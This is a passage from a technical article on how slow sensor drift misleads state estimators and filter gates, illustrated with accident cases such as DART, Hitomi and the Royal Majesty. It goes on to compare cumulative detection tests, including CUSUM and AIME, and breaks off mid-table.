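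The noise figures often don't describe the sensors accurately. In *When Your State Estimator Has Lost The Plot*, Lanegger, Oleynikova and colleagues (2026) explain that teams tend to adjust these figures until the robot performs acceptably in its usual surroundings, which often leaves the stated uncertainty too small, as it was in the paper's flight tests.

An adaptive filter raises its assumed sensor noise only when the innovations look too large, though in principle this could still let it do better. Gao, Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Variable Gain Robust Estimation Algorithm Based on Quality Evaluation of Measurement Information*, simulated a drone whose satellite fixes went gradually wrong for 50 seconds. The adaptive filter used the normalised innovation squared from one reading at a time, which crossed its threshold after seven seconds. Meanwhile, the navigation errors grew, and they shrank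 only slowly after the fault ended.

Their own detector took one second. It is more sensitive because it combines the innovation with the residual left after the previous update. In a constant-gain filter, however, both quantities level off under a ramp (at 0.25 m and 0.2 m in the lane example), so a slow enough ramp should escape detection here as well.

### Bias states that absorb the wrong error

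Carpenter and D'Souza recommend that filters estimate the biases of their sensors. The simulation in *Fault Detection and Exclusion for Tightly Coupled GNSS/INS System* shows how well this can work. The filter estimates a slowly changing accelerometer error and subtracts it at every cycle. The simulation's designers tested the accelerometer with sudden steps because they expected a slow ramp to have little effect on the position or the innovations.

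That correction is right as long as the satellite fixes are accurate. If they drift, the same bias states can absorb an error that didn't come from the inertial unit.

For example, suppose the lane vehicle's filter has a bias state for the wheel-speed sensor, so that it can correct for worn tyres. This state has the same role in the equations as the velocity in the alpha-beta filter. When the position sensor drifts by 0.05 m per second, the filter estimates that the healthy wheel-speed sensor reads 0.05 m per second too low and adjusts its readings to match, and the innovation returns to zero. If an alarm later makes the vehicle discard the position sensor, the false correction remains and adds another 3 m of error per minute.

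Lanegger and colleagues report that in estimators for flying robots that combine an inertial unit with a camera, lidar or radar, disturbances missing from the model often show up as changes in the estimated inertial biases, which serve as a "dumping ground". The residuals then stay small and the stated uncertainty looks consistent, but the position and attitude are wrong. An implausible bias estimate can therefore be a useful warning, but not a reliable one, because a false correction can also look plausible. For example, a false wheel-speed correction of 0.05 m per second at a speed of 10 m per second is only half a percent, less than ordinary tyre wear can cause.

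An obvious remedy is to give the position sensor a bias state of its own. The trouble is that the sensor measures the sum of the true position and its own bias, and a hundred readings of a sum do not reveal its two parts. The filter divides each innovation according to the noise the designer assumed. If Q₁ is the variance allowed per step for the vehicle's motion and Q₂ the variance allowed for the bias, the share of the drift that goes into the position is eventually

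Q₁ / (Q₁ + Q₂)

With Q₁ at 0.04 m² and Q₂ at 0.01 m², four fifths of the drift, or 24 m, has entered the position estimate after ten minutes. The stated standard deviation now grows, because position and bias are hard to separate in the filter's model, but it reaches only about 2.2 m. A larger Q₂ would make the estimate follow the drift less and increase the stated uncertainty, but it would also make a healthy sensor less useful.

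To estimate the bias, the filter needs a second measurement that depends on the position but doesn't share the same bias. Without one, the estimate depends a good deal on the filter's model of how the bias changes. Carpenter and D'Souza prefer Gauss-Markov models, in which the estimated bias decays towards zero unless new readings support it, to models that treat the bias as a constant or a random walk. The decay keeps a false bias estimate from persisting indefinitely after its cause is gone.

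### A neural network that followed the fault

Estimators other than Kalman filters also follow a faulty sensor. Cao, Niazi and colleagues (2023), in *Sensor Fault Detection and Isolation in Autonomous Nonlinear Systems*, used neural networks to build an observer, an algorithm that reconstructs a system's full state from its measurements. They tested it in simulation on ten coupled oscillators, with sensors measuring five of them. The readings drive a linear system with 105 internal quantities. A network trained on fault-free data converts these quantities into an estimate of the oscillators' state, which gives a prediction for each sensor.

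The method uses two tests. The first detects that some sensor is faulty when a residual (the difference between a reading and its prediction) exceeds a calculated limit. The second identifies the faulty sensor from how fast each residual changes, because a fault in one sensor can also enlarge the residuals of others.

Two sudden offsets, in different sensors and at different times, produced clear spikes, and the software identified both sensors. Then the team added a smooth S-shaped error to a third sensor. The observer's estimate followed the false readings, so the residual stayed small. The first test detected a fault, but the second could not locate it. The software did locate growing noise and a growing oscillation, both with a short delay.

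The observer's own errors decay quickly, within about a fifteenth of the simulation's time unit, so it behaves much like a high-gain filter. The evidence is limited, because the simulation used oscillators, which are very different from a vehicle, and the S-shaped error was only one case. But the method was based on the assumption that faults are irregular and abrupt compared with a system's normal signals, which is the opposite of how slow drift behaves.

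### Would a lower gain or better inertial sensors help?

A high gain hides the drift, but a lower gain works well for this fault because it raises r/K, the value at which the innovation settles. At a gain of 0.01, the innovation would settle at 5 m. Its mean would reach the gate, now about 2.7 m, after 77 seconds, when the estimate would be wrong by only 1.2 m.

When the prediction is wrong, a lower gain makes the error of the estimate larger. Suppose the position sensor is healthy but worn tyres make the distance measured from the wheels 1% too large. At 10 m per second, this is an error of m = 0.1 m per second. The same recursion applies with m in place of r, so the size of the innovation settles at m/K and the error of the estimate at (1 − K)m/K. The table leaves out the gate to show the effect of the gain alone.

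| Gain | Mean innovation under the drift | Error after ten minutes of drift | Error from worn tyres, position sensor healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 m | 29.8 m | 0.4 m |
| 0.05 | 1.0 m | 29.1 m | 1.9 m |
| 0.01 | 5.0 m | 25.1 m | 9.9 m |

The gate makes the case in the last row worse. After about half a minute, the tyre error pushes the mean innovation to the gate, and the filter starts to reject the healthy position sensor. It then relies more and more on the prediction from the worn tyres, whose error grows by 6 m per minute. Such a low gain is safe only if the prediction is as accurate as the gain implies.

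In a more extreme example from Serakos, an alpha-beta filter tracked a simulated missile whose acceleration rose to about eight times gravity, with one noise-free reading per second. The error at burnout was 315 m with α at 0.431 and 4,414 m with α at 0.132. A Kalman filter with a suitable model of the missile's acceleration was off by 1.55 m. Few vehicles accelerate like a missile, but the example shows that improving a filter's prediction can help much more than changing its gain.

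Better inertial sensors improve the prediction, so lowering the gain degrades the estimate less. They also let the vehicle continue for longer without satellites. Lee and O'Laughlin calculated that an airliner in straight flight can stay within 0.3 nautical miles for 4.5 minutes with a gyroscope bias of 1 degree per hour, for 12 minutes with 0.1 degrees per hour, and for 30 minutes with 0.01. Each tenfold reduction in bias makes this time about two and a half times as long.

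Better inertial sensors give only limited help in detecting drift from a single reading, because even a perfect prediction leaves the position sensor's own noise in the innovation. In the lane example, a perfect prediction would reduce the innovation's standard deviation only from 1 m to 0.89 m. Zhang and colleagues confirm that poorer inertial sensors make such a test less sensitive, but in their simulations the smallest fault it could reliably detect depended mainly on the satellite noise.

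The larger benefit comes from letting a good inertial unit run without corrections and comparing its position with the position sensor's. After ten minutes, the gyroscope bias of the industrial unit in the earlier calculation caused an error of 17 km, and its accelerometer bias added another 1.8 km. A navigation-grade unit has a thousandth of the gyroscope bias and a hundredth of the accelerometer bias, so each would cause an error of about 17 m. That is just about accurate enough to reveal a 30 m drift in the position sensor, provided that sensor has not been correcting the inertial unit during that time.

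## Tracing how a wrong estimate leads to an untested state: lessons from accidents

An error in the state estimate does harm only when some part of the system acts on it. To find out how dangerous a drift is, engineers need to list every software rule that uses the estimate and work out what each rule does when the estimate is wrong. Accident reports are a good guide because their investigators traced how real errors passed through the software.

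### Following an error into the decision logic

Suppose the lane vehicle's position sensor drifts backwards at the usual 0.05 m per second. After ten minutes, the vehicle's estimated position is about 30 m behind its true position. The vehicle now approaches a crossing, where it has to stop at a line.

| Rule in the software | Intended effect | Effect with the wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Start braking 50 m before the line | Vehicle stops at the line | Braking starts 20 m before the line, and the vehicle stops 30 m beyond it |
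| Switch to crossing mode 20 m before the line | Vehicle watches for cross traffic in time | The mode changes 10 m after the line |
| Emergency stop if the vehicle passes the line | Catches a braking failure | Never acts, because the estimated position does not pass the line |
| Reject readings more than 3 m from the prediction | Keeps out faulty readings | Keeps out correct readings if the sensor suddenly recovers |

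The emergency stop and the gate are meant to catch errors, but both check against the wrong estimate. If the sensor recovers gradually, its readings pass the gate and bring the estimate back to the true value. But if it recovers suddenly, perhaps because the receiver restarts, the gate rejects the first correct reading in ten minutes. The Patriot battery at Dhahran failed in much the same way, because its range gate had shifted away from the real missile.

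Many systems also have a reset, which discards the estimate and starts again from the latest readings. A reset can correct a wrong estimate only if those readings are right.

### DART: a reset that brought the error back

DART (Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology) was a NASA spacecraft meant to approach an old satellite, MUBLCOM, and manoeuvre around it without help from the ground. It launched on 15 April 2005 and collided with MUBLCOM less than eleven hours later. Export rules kept the full investigation report from the public, but NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results* describes the causes.

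For most of the flight, DART's software calculated its position and speed relative to the satellite from GPS receivers on both spacecraft. When its estimated position differed too much from the measured one, the software reset by discarding its estimates of position and speed and starting again from the readings of DART's primary GPS receiver. That receiver's velocity readings were always wrong by about 0.6 m per second, so the new estimate moved away from the measured position until the software reset again. This happened about once every three minutes throughout the mission. Without correction, a velocity error of that size adds up to 108 m in three minutes.

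The receiver's fault was a known bug, but the DART team had never installed the fix. Most of the team thought that the navigation software didn't use the receiver's velocity. Few knew that a change to the reset logic had made it do so. The simulated receiver in the preflight tests therefore measured velocity perfectly, and the simulations never showed the cycle of resets. The software was required to tolerate velocity errors of up to 2 m per second, but in flight it failed with an error less than a third that size.

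The wrong velocity could keep the cycle going only because the filter's gain was low. Late in the project, engineers found a missing unit conversion in a simulation model. After correcting it, they lowered the gain to improve the simulated performance at close range. Because launch was near, the project skipped testing the new gain with the flight hardware and software. After the accident, investigators used the preflight test data to show that the original gain would have broken the cycle.

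NASA gives neither the gain nor the reset limit, but the lane example shows why the gain matters so much. Say the position sensor is healthy, the software's figure for the vehicle's speed is wrong by a constant m = 0.6 m per second, and the software resets when the innovation reaches 3 m. As in the calculation for worn tyres, the innovation grows towards m/K:

- With a gain of 0.3, it levels off at 2 m. The position stays wrong by 1.4 m, but the software never resets.
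- With a gain of 0.1, it would level off at 6 m, so it crosses the limit after seven readings. The reset restores the same wrong speed, and the software resets every seven seconds from then on.

DART's software also estimated velocity, so a higher gain would probably have reduced the velocity error as well.

### A missed waypoint and a collision alarm on the same data

The wrong navigation data made DART fire its thrusters far more often than planned. People on the ground watched it use up its propellant but could not intervene, because DART had no way to receive commands.

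At close range, the Advanced Video Guidance Sensor, which bounced laser light off reflectors on the satellite, should have taken over. Between 500 and 200 m away it could measure only the direction to the satellite, and within 200 m it could also measure the distance. The software would start using the distance only after DART had flown through an imaginary sphere, 6.3 m in radius, located 200 m behind the satellite. DART missed the sphere by less than 2 m. A velocity error of 0.6 m per second produces a position error of 2 m in a little over three seconds.

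After that, DART was in an untested state. The video sensor supplied an increasingly accurate direction, so DART steered straight at the satellite, but its distance still came from the faulty estimate. The switching rule made this worse because it required a pass through a small sphere, which a spacecraft may get only one chance to make. A rule based on distance alone would have acted a little early or a little late, since a spacecraft on its way to a satellite has to come within 200 m at some point.

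DART's collision avoidance function activated 1 minute and 23 seconds before the impact, or about 125 m from the satellite at the final closing speed. But the function used the same navigation data as the guidance system. At the moment of impact, DART was moving towards the satellite at 1.5 m per second, while its software estimated that it was 130 m away and retreating at 0.3 m per second. The velocity estimate was therefore wrong by 1.8 m per second, three times the receiver's bias, so the software had amplified the original error.

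The mission ended because the software also overestimated how fast DART was using gas. Almost four minutes after the collision, it calculated that the gas had run low and switched to the departure phase, although about 30% remained in the tank. Both spacecraft survived, but DART met none of its 14 objectives for the close-range phase.

The project's failure analysis had covered the loss of a navigation component but not a component that kept working badly, which is harder for a fusion filter to handle than a dropout. The investigators recommended that future spacecraft of this kind carry a collision sensor completely independent of the main navigation sensors.

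### Hitomi: a bias estimate that stuck

Whereas DART's software accepted a wrong reading at every reset, the software on the Japanese X-ray observatory Hitomi rejected correct readings for hours. The satellite broke up on 26 March 2016, less than six weeks after launch. The *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016), from Japan's space agency, JAXA, reconstructs how this happened.

Hitomi calculated its attitude from gyroscopes and corrected it with a star tracker, a camera that recognises star patterns. A Kalman filter combined the two and estimated the gyroscopes' bias. At about 03:22 Japanese time, the satellite finished turning towards a new target. The Earth blocked the star tracker's view until 04:00. At about 04:10, the tracker began delivering data again and the filter restarted.

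The designers had given the filter a high gain after each restart so that observations could begin sooner. This pushed the bias estimate too high, as it had after earlier manoeuvres, but each of those times further star tracker readings had soon brought it down. This time the tracker seems to have lost its stars and gone back to searching for them. The bias estimate stopped updating and stayed at 21.7 degrees per hour.

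The satellite was not rotating, but the software subtracted this false bias from the gyroscope readings and calculated that it was. The control system used the reaction wheels (heavy wheels whose changes in speed turn the satellite the other way) to counter this apparent rotation. This set the satellite turning at about 21.7 degrees per hour, slower than the hour hand of a clock, while its estimated attitude remained on target.

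By about 04:14 the star tracker had found its stars again and was measuring the true attitude. But the software ignored the tracker whenever it differed from the estimate by more than 1 degree. For an estimate that moves away from the truth at a rate u, a gate of fixed width L locks out a correct sensor after a gap in its data of

t = L / u

With L at 1 degree and u at 21.7 degrees per hour, t is about 2 minutes and 46 seconds. The gap on 26 March lasted up to four minutes, long enough for the error to reach about 1.4 degrees. If the star tracker had recovered a minute or two sooner, its readings would probably have passed the gate and corrected the bias.

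The designers included this gate because the star tracker's readings sometimes contained large isolated errors, and the gyroscopes were accurate enough to bridge short gaps. They also expected that ground operators could step in if necessary. Hitomi had a second star tracker, but it was not in use that day because its settings were not yet final.

### How a slow rotation destroyed the satellite

A Sun sensor would have shown the problem within a few hours. The satellite was rotating at 21.7 degrees per hour, so by the last radio contact, 5.7 hours after the rotation began, it had turned about 124 degrees. The side with the solar panels should face within 30 degrees of the Sun, but according to JAXA it was about 123 degrees from the Sun at that contact.

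Hitomi had Sun sensors, but its software didn't use them for this check. According to JAXA, the sensors were accurate only within 20 degrees, while normal observations could need up to 30. A check based on them could have interrupted observations unnecessarily, so the designers had the software calculate the Sun's direction from the estimated attitude instead. Because that estimate was wrong, the calculated direction stayed where it should be and the software raised no alarm.

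They had considered two alarms as alternatives but included neither. One would have gone off when the star tracker stopped updating the filter. The other would have gone off when the Sun left the sensors' full field of view at 41 degrees, which would take about two hours from a direct view at 21.7 degrees per hour. Instead, operators were to watch a count of missed star tracker updates in the satellite's data, but the project did not explain this task to them well enough. Ground stations had contact with Hitomi three times during the rotation. Their data showed unusual temperatures and, in two of the contacts, low power, but nobody diagnosed the wrong attitude in time.

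The error then spread to another system. Reaction wheels gradually store angular momentum, and Hitomi removed it with electromagnets that push against the Earth's magnetic field. The software needs to know the satellite's attitude to push in the right direction. Because its attitude estimate was wrong, the electromagnets didn't work properly, and the stored momentum rose to 112 newton-metre-seconds, close to the limit of 120.

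When the momentum passed the limit, the satellite switched to a fallback mode that uses thrusters. This mode was designed quite well for such a fault. It switched to backup gyroscopes and a backup computer, and used the Sun sensors to search for the Sun. However, its thruster parameters were wrong. A month earlier, an operator at a support company had calculated new ones with a development tool that had no manual, and had not known that negative values had to be entered as positive ones. The company did not test the parameters in its simulator. JAXA did not notice that the test had been skipped, and had the parameters sent to the satellite on 28 February.

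The thrusters therefore sped up the rotation they should have stopped. JAXA calculates that the solar panels would break off at about 150 degrees per second and parts of the extended boom at 90. The lower of these speeds is roughly 15,000 times as fast as the rotation that the false bias had caused.

Some steps of this account are better supported than others, because the satellite was out of contact between 03:13 and 05:49 and JAXA could not retrieve the data recorded during that period.

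| Step | Basis in JAXA's account |
|---|---|
| Bias estimate stuck at 21.7° per hour | Confirmed by data from the satellite |
| Star tracker lost its stars after 04:10 | Estimated |
| Too few bright stars in view | Estimated from earlier events and the tracker's field of view |
| Software rejected the star tracker's later readings | Listed as fact |
| False bias caused the rotation | Supported by simulation with the on-board software |
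| Stored momentum reached 112 of 120 | Confirmed by data, and simulation agrees |
| Switch to thrusters between 10:06 and 10:10 | Estimated |
| Wrong signs in the thruster parameters | Listed as fact |
| Thrusters sped up the rotation | Supported by simulation |
| Panels and boom broke off | Supported by structural analysis and observations from the ground |

The links that matter most for slow drift, the stuck bias and the rejected readings, are among the best supported.

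### The same kind of gate above the Moon

A gate can also reject a correct sensor without any prior drift. On 26 April 2023, the Japanese company ispace tried to land its first spacecraft on the Moon. SpaceNews reports that the altitude calculated from the inertial unit had initially converged with the laser rangefinder's measurements. Then the lander flew over the rim of a crater, a cliff about 3 km high, and the measured altitude rose sharply.

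According to ispace (2023), the measurement was right but differed from the estimate by more than the software allowed. The software treated the sensor as faulty and rejected its altitude readings from then on. At the scheduled landing time, the estimated altitude was zero while the lander was still about 5 km up. It had slowed to less than 1 m per second, as planned for touchdown, and continued to descend slowly until it ran out of fuel and fell.

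The final error was larger than the height of the cliff. Inertial drift may explain part of the difference.

The company had included this gate to protect the lander against a faulty altimeter, and it had run many landing simulations. But it had moved the landing site after the critical design review of February 2021, and the simulations did not adequately represent the terrain on the new route. A faulty altimeter can produce any values, but the rejected readings rose by about the height of the cliff just as the lander passed over it. Comparing the readings with a terrain map could have revealed the cause of the jump, if the position estimate was accurate enough to find the right place on the map.

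### An alarm that compared a position with itself

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at about noon on 9 June 1995. The next evening it ran aground near Nantucket with 1,509 people on board, about 17 nautical miles (31 km) from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), traces the error to a loose cable.

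About 52 minutes after departure, the cable came away from the GPS antenna. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, calculating the position from the ship's compass heading and speed. It marked its output as invalid, but the autopilot's software did not check for that mark. The receiver also continued to identify itself as a GPS receiver. Its makers relied on the mark to indicate bad data, while the autopilot's makers expected a receiver without satellites to send empty fields or nothing.

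The autopilot had an alarm for bad positions. It calculated the ship's position by dead reckoning and sounded the alarm if the GPS position was more than 200 m away. This comparison is sensible as long as the GPS position comes from satellites. After the receiver switched modes, however, both positions came from the same compass and speed log, so they were practically identical and the alarm did not sound for the rest of the voyage.

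Wind and current slowly pushed the ship 17 miles off course in about 33 and a half hours, an average of half a knot, or 0.26 m per second. At that rate, an alarm with a 200 m threshold would have sounded after about 13 minutes if it had compared the ship's estimated position with its true position.

The ship also carried Loran-C, a radio navigation system with transmitters on land, and the Loran-C position was correct at the site of the grounding. Near Bermuda, officers expected the Loran-C and GPS positions to agree to within a mile, so comparing them should have revealed the fault after about two hours. The chief officer testified that he compared them late on the second afternoon and found them only a mile apart, but by then the difference should have been around 14 miles. The investigators concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two systems.

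The officers plotted the ship's position on a chart every hour, but they took the coordinates from the GPS receiver, which displayed the letters DR, for dead reckoning, the whole time. The radar showed a buoy where they expected the one at the entrance to the traffic lanes, but it was a different buoy, about 17 miles west of that one. The depth alarm could have warned them perhaps 40 minutes before the grounding, but someone had left it at 0 m, the setting for harbours, instead of 3 m.

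NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1995), issued two months after the accident, calls this a "silent" failure and concludes that a systematic analysis of possible failures would probably have revealed it. Such an analysis could have led the designers to monitor GPS and Loran-C together, have the autopilot check the validity mark, or add a continuous alarm to the receiver. After the accident, the ship's owner fitted a receiver that sends empty position fields when it has no satellite signal.

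In October 2023, the ferry Marco Polo went off course after losing its GPS signal and ran aground twice off southern Sweden, spilling heavy fuel oil. *MARCO POLO* (2025), the report by the Swedish accident investigators (SHK), attributes the accident to poor procedures for navigating safely without GPS and notes that the bridge crew had relied on a single method of navigation.

### Interference with an airliner's navigation

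Interference with satellite signals can give an aircraft a wrong position that looks valid. On the night of 1 December 2025, a Dan Air Airbus A319 was flying from London Luton to Bacău in Romania. According to Deșteptarea's news report *Serious Incident Involving Dan Air Airbus A319 During Approach to Bacău*, air traffic controllers told the crew that radar showed the aircraft about 3.5 nautical miles (6.5 km) from the position on its displays. The crew took longer to recognize the problem because the instruments still looked normal.

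Ten minutes later, a terrain warning sounded and the crew broke off the approach. The aircraft had been about four nautical miles to the right of the radio beam that marks the runway's centre line. It landed safely on the second attempt, with guidance from controllers.

The airline's internal investigation found no lasting technical fault and attributed the error to false satellite signals. Romania's accident investigators opened their own inquiry, so the airline's account is not the official finding.

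The order in which an aircraft falls back on other sensors helps explain how this can happen. In the standard design that Airbus describes, the position comes mainly from an inertial system tightly coupled with satellite positioning. If the satellite data are lost, the aircraft uses radio beacons together with the inertial system, and if the beacons are lost too, it uses the inertial system alone. This works well when the satellite signal disappears. But the aircraft may not treat a wrong but plausible signal as lost, and by the time it does, the inertial position may already include some of the error.

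IFALPA's *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference and Signal Manipulation* (2026), a bulletin from the international pilots' federation, warns that wrong satellite data can mislead the inertial system, override more robust sensors and cause false terrain warnings. The warning at Bacău, whether false or real, prompted a safe response. But the same bad data can affect the system that issued it, and with a different position error, such a system could fail to warn of a real mountain nearby.

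An automatic response can also depend on a correct position estimate. On 29 March 2025, a small drone, one of 540 in a light show in Durham, England, climbed to 196 m and left its permitted area. Its motors then cut out automatically, as designed. According to the AAIB, the British air accident investigators, vibration, possibly from a worn motor, had led to wrong position and altitude estimates. Cutting the motors is safe only if the drone is still above the 60 m strip that the organisers had kept free of people around the display, but this drone came down in a hedge 50 m beyond the strip.

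### Shared data, ignored evidence and design errors

In each of the larger cases, correct information existed while the estimate was wrong.

| Case | Estimated situation | True situation | Information that could have revealed the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DART | 130 m from the satellite, retreating | Hitting it at 1.5 m per second | Distance from the video sensor, never switched on |
| Hitomi | On target, not rotating | Turned by more than 100°, still rotating | Star tracker, Sun sensors, falling power |
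| ispace lander | At the surface | About 5 km above it | Laser rangefinder |
| Royal Majesty | In the traffic lane | About 17 nautical miles to the west | Loran-C, water depth, validity mark |
| Dan Air A319 | On the displayed route | Several nautical miles away | Air traffic control radar |

Hitomi and the ispace lander already had the sensor they needed, but their software rejected its readings, so another sensor would not necessarily have prevented these accidents. When an estimate and a sensor disagree, a fixed rule for choosing between them will be wrong for some faults. DART's software used the sensor's reading at each reset and took in its bias, while the software of Hitomi and the ispace lander kept the estimate. To decide between the estimate and the sensor, software needs another source of information that neither has influenced.

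A long run of rejected readings shows that something is wrong, but not whether the fault is in the sensor or the estimate. If the sensor and filter are healthy and the errors are Gaussian and independent, a gate at three standard deviations rejects five readings in a row only about once in seven trillion sets of five.

DART's collision avoidance, Hitomi's Sun check and the Royal Majesty's position alarm all failed because they shared data with the system they were supposed to check. The shared fraction c in the earlier formula for common-cause drift is 1 in such cases, so the safety function fails whenever the estimate does. Engineers can find such sharing on paper by tracing each input of a safety function back to the sensors it came from.

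Slow sensor drift in the strict sense played a smaller part in these accidents than wrong estimates did. DART is the clearest case of drift, because a constant velocity bias caused a growing position error, but the accident also required a badly chosen gain, a reset that used a faulty reading and a waypoint that was too small. Hitomi's gyroscopes were almost certainly healthy. The filter's bias estimate was wrong, the gate and the Sun check were badly designed, and the thruster parameters were wrong because of an operating error. On the Royal Majesty, a broken connection removed the correction for wind and current, and a mismatch between two manufacturers' designs hid the loss. The ispace accident resulted from a real change in the terrain and a gate that could not allow for it, with no known sensor drift.

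These cases therefore provide some evidence of how software handles a wrong estimate, whatever its cause, but little evidence of how often sensors drift. Slow errors can also leave time to respond, which was almost six hours for Hitomi and more than a day for the Royal Majesty. That time helps only if someone notices the error and the system has a fallback mode that works.

Some of the warning signs had appeared before without causing harm. Hitomi's bias estimate had jumped after earlier manoeuvres, and its star trackers had briefly lost their stars or delivered invalid data 19 times since launch. Each problem had resolved itself when it occurred alone, but on 26 March both occurred within about four minutes.

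## Choosing a test that adds up evidence over time

In the lane example, the drift leaves a mean innovation of only 0.25 m (the drift per reading divided by the gain) among noise of about a metre. A gate checks each reading by itself, so it can't detect this offset, but several hundred readings together can reveal it. Cumulative tests add up evidence over many readings, and they differ mainly in what they add up and how far back they go.

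To make the tests comparable, the calculations below use a false-alarm probability of 1 in 100,000 per reading, or about one false alarm every 28 hours at one reading per second. They assume that the innovations are Gaussian and independent, with the variance S that the filter predicts. They also ignore the gate and the first few seconds of the drift, when the mean innovation is still growing. This start-up phase adds about four readings.

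### Why the sign matters

The simplest cumulative test averages the last n innovations, keeping their signs:

A = (1/n) Σ ν(j)

In normal operation, positive and negative noise largely cancel, so A scatters around zero with a standard deviation of √(S/n). The test raises an alarm when A is more than λ standard deviations from zero, and λ is 4.42 for the chosen false-alarm probability. Drift pushes every innovation the same way and does not cancel. If δ is the mean innovation it causes, the average reaches the threshold when

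n = λ²S / δ²

With S at 1 m² and δ at 0.25 m, that takes 312 readings. By then the sensor is wrong by 15.6 m and the estimate by almost as much, yet the test has only an even chance of raising an alarm. For a 99.9% chance with one full window, n has to be about 900, and the sensor error reaches 45 m.

The main alternative adds up the normalised innovations squared:

W = Σ ν(j)² / S

For a healthy sensor, W averages n, with a standard deviation of √(2n). The drift adds only δ²/S, or 0.0625, per reading. Here only high values count as suspicious, so λ is 4.26, and the drift reaches the threshold when

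n = 2λ²S² / δ⁴

This comes to about 9,300 readings, or more than two and a half hours, by which time the sensor is wrong by 466 m. (Using the exact chi-square distribution instead of a Gaussian approximation gives about 9,700.)

Squaring makes the test thirty times slower because it discards the innovation's sign, and only a consistent sign distinguishes this drift from noise. A small mean innovation also becomes much smaller when squared. If the drift were half as fast, the signed average would need four times as many readings and the sum of squares sixteen times as many.

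A sum of squares detects faults that a signed average misses. If a sensor's noise variance grows by half, its innovations still average zero, but the sum of squares has a 50% chance of detecting the change after about 150 readings. Gammelli and colleagues recommend tracking a moving average of each sensor's normalised innovation squared to detect slow degradation. This works well for growing noise and for drift that is large compared with the noise, but it would be poor at detecting the drift in the lane example.

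The threshold for such an average has to match the length of the window. Chidambaram and colleagues compare the average with the chi-square limit for a single reading, which is 3.84 for one measurement at 95% confidence. The correct limit for an average of 100 readings is about 1.24, so a test that uses 3.84 would miss many drifts that it could have detected. The gate also lowers the average of the accepted squares by 3%, which offsets nearly half of the 6% that the drift adds.

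A small computer doesn't have to store the whole window. Low, Bell and D'Amico (2025), in *Flight-Ready Precise and Robust Carrier-Phase GNSS Navigation Software for Distributed Space Systems*, update a running mean with each new residual:

μ = (1 − ρ) μ + ρν

The running mean gradually gives less weight to older readings. With ρ, the weight of the newest reading, at about 0.0064, the mean is as steady as an average of 312 readings. The satellite software also keeps a running variance and counts the residuals that fall far from the mean. In a simulation, it detected sudden jumps in the signals of six satellites and recovered after one orbit. The team did not show how it handles slow drift. Counting outliers around a running mean could easily miss slow drift because the mean moves with it, so the mean also needs a limit.

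### CUSUM

The best window for a signed average depends on the drift rate, which nobody knows in advance. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, has no fixed window. For drift in the positive direction, it calculates

g(k) = max[0, g(k−1) + ν(k) − δ/2]

and raises an alarm when g exceeds a threshold h. Here δ is the mean innovation that the designer wants to detect. Subtracting half of it each time pulls g down to zero while the sensor is healthy. Under the expected drift, g instead grows by an average of δ/2 per reading. A second sum with the signs reversed covers drift in the other direction.

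*Robust Quickest Change Detection in Multi-Stream Non-Stationary Processes* (2024) gives the classical rule for the threshold. If false alarms should be at least N readings apart on average, the threshold for Gaussian innovations is

h = (S/δ) ln N

For N = 100,000 and δ = 0.25 m, h is 46 m. Since g grows by 0.125 m per reading, it reaches h after about 370 readings, when the sensor is wrong by 18 m.

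As false alarms become very rare, no test can do much better than this in the worst case. According to *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), the smallest possible average delay approaches ln N / I, where I measures how well one reading distinguishes a faulty sensor from a healthy one. For a shift in the mean of Gaussian noise, I is δ²/(2S), so the delay is again about 370 readings. The statistician Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that CUSUM reaches this limit, according to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work.

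The limit is approximate. A finer approximation shows that with h at 46 m, false alarms would be about four million readings apart, or 50 days instead of 28 hours. A designer who can accept one false alarm every 28 hours could lower h to 31 m, which would cut the average delay to about 230 readings, or 11 m of sensor error. The signed average also has some margin. Its successive windows share most of their readings, so false alarms come in clusters, and the clusters are much further apart than 28 hours. The figures of 312 and 370 readings therefore show that both tests are much faster than the sum of squares, but not which of the two is faster. *Practical Aspects of False Alarm Control for Change Point Detection* warns more generally that designers often have to approximate the average time to a false alarm, and that this average is not always informative.

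CUSUM's weakness is that it works best for one drift rate. The next table uses the finer approximation for a test with δ = 0.25 m and h = 46 m.

| Actual drift | Average time to alarm | Sensor error by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m per second | 2 minutes | 12 m |
| 0.05 m per second | 6 minutes | 17 m |
| 0.025 m per second | 37 minutes | 56 m |
| 0.0125 m per second | about 13 hours | about 570 m |

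At a drift rate of 0.025 m per second, the mean innovation equals the amount the test subtracts, so the sum can reach the threshold only through noise. A designer who is unsure of the drift rate can run several sums with different values of δ.

CUSUM's performance also depends on its input. Gustafsson, in *Statistical Signal Processing Approaches to Fault Detection*, describes a version that adds up squared residuals after subtracting their expected value. This version suits faults whose direction is unknown, but in the lane example it would need roughly 12,000 readings to detect the drift.

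### AIME's three windows

Litton developed AIME (Autonomous Integrity Monitored Extrapolation) for airliners. The method runs several signed averages in parallel. According to its patent application, *Assured-Integrity Monitored-Extrapolation Navigation Apparatus* (1995), ordinary tests of a filter's residuals cannot detect a satellite error that grows by less than 1 m per second. AIME therefore collects one reading per second in cycles of 150 seconds and keeps the last 12 cycles, or 30 minutes.

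Lee and O'Laughlin describe its three test statistics. One uses the innovations of the current 2.5-minute cycle, and the other two use averages over 10 and 30 minutes. With several satellites, the innovation is a list of numbers, and AIME averages each satellite's innovations before it squares anything:

ν̄ = V Σ S(j)⁻¹ν(j),  V = [Σ S(j)⁻¹]⁻¹,  s = ν̄ᵀV⁻¹ν̄

The first formula is an average that gives more weight to more precise innovations, and V is its expected variance. The statistic s follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom per satellite. Because the averaging comes first, noise can cancel while a steady drift in one satellite remains. With a single measurement of constant variance, the test is the same as the signed average above.

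The lane example shows what each window contributes. Suppose the window holds n readings and the drift began j seconds ago. The sum of the innovations is then about jr/K, and it has to reach λ√(nS). The sensor error at that moment, jr, is

b = λK√(nS)

The formula no longer contains the drift rate, so each window has its own sensor error at which it raises the alarm. This holds only if the drift is fast enough to reach that error before the window moves past the start of the drift.

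| Window | Sensor error at the alarm | Slowest drift it can detect with an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 minutes | 11 m | 0.07 m per second |
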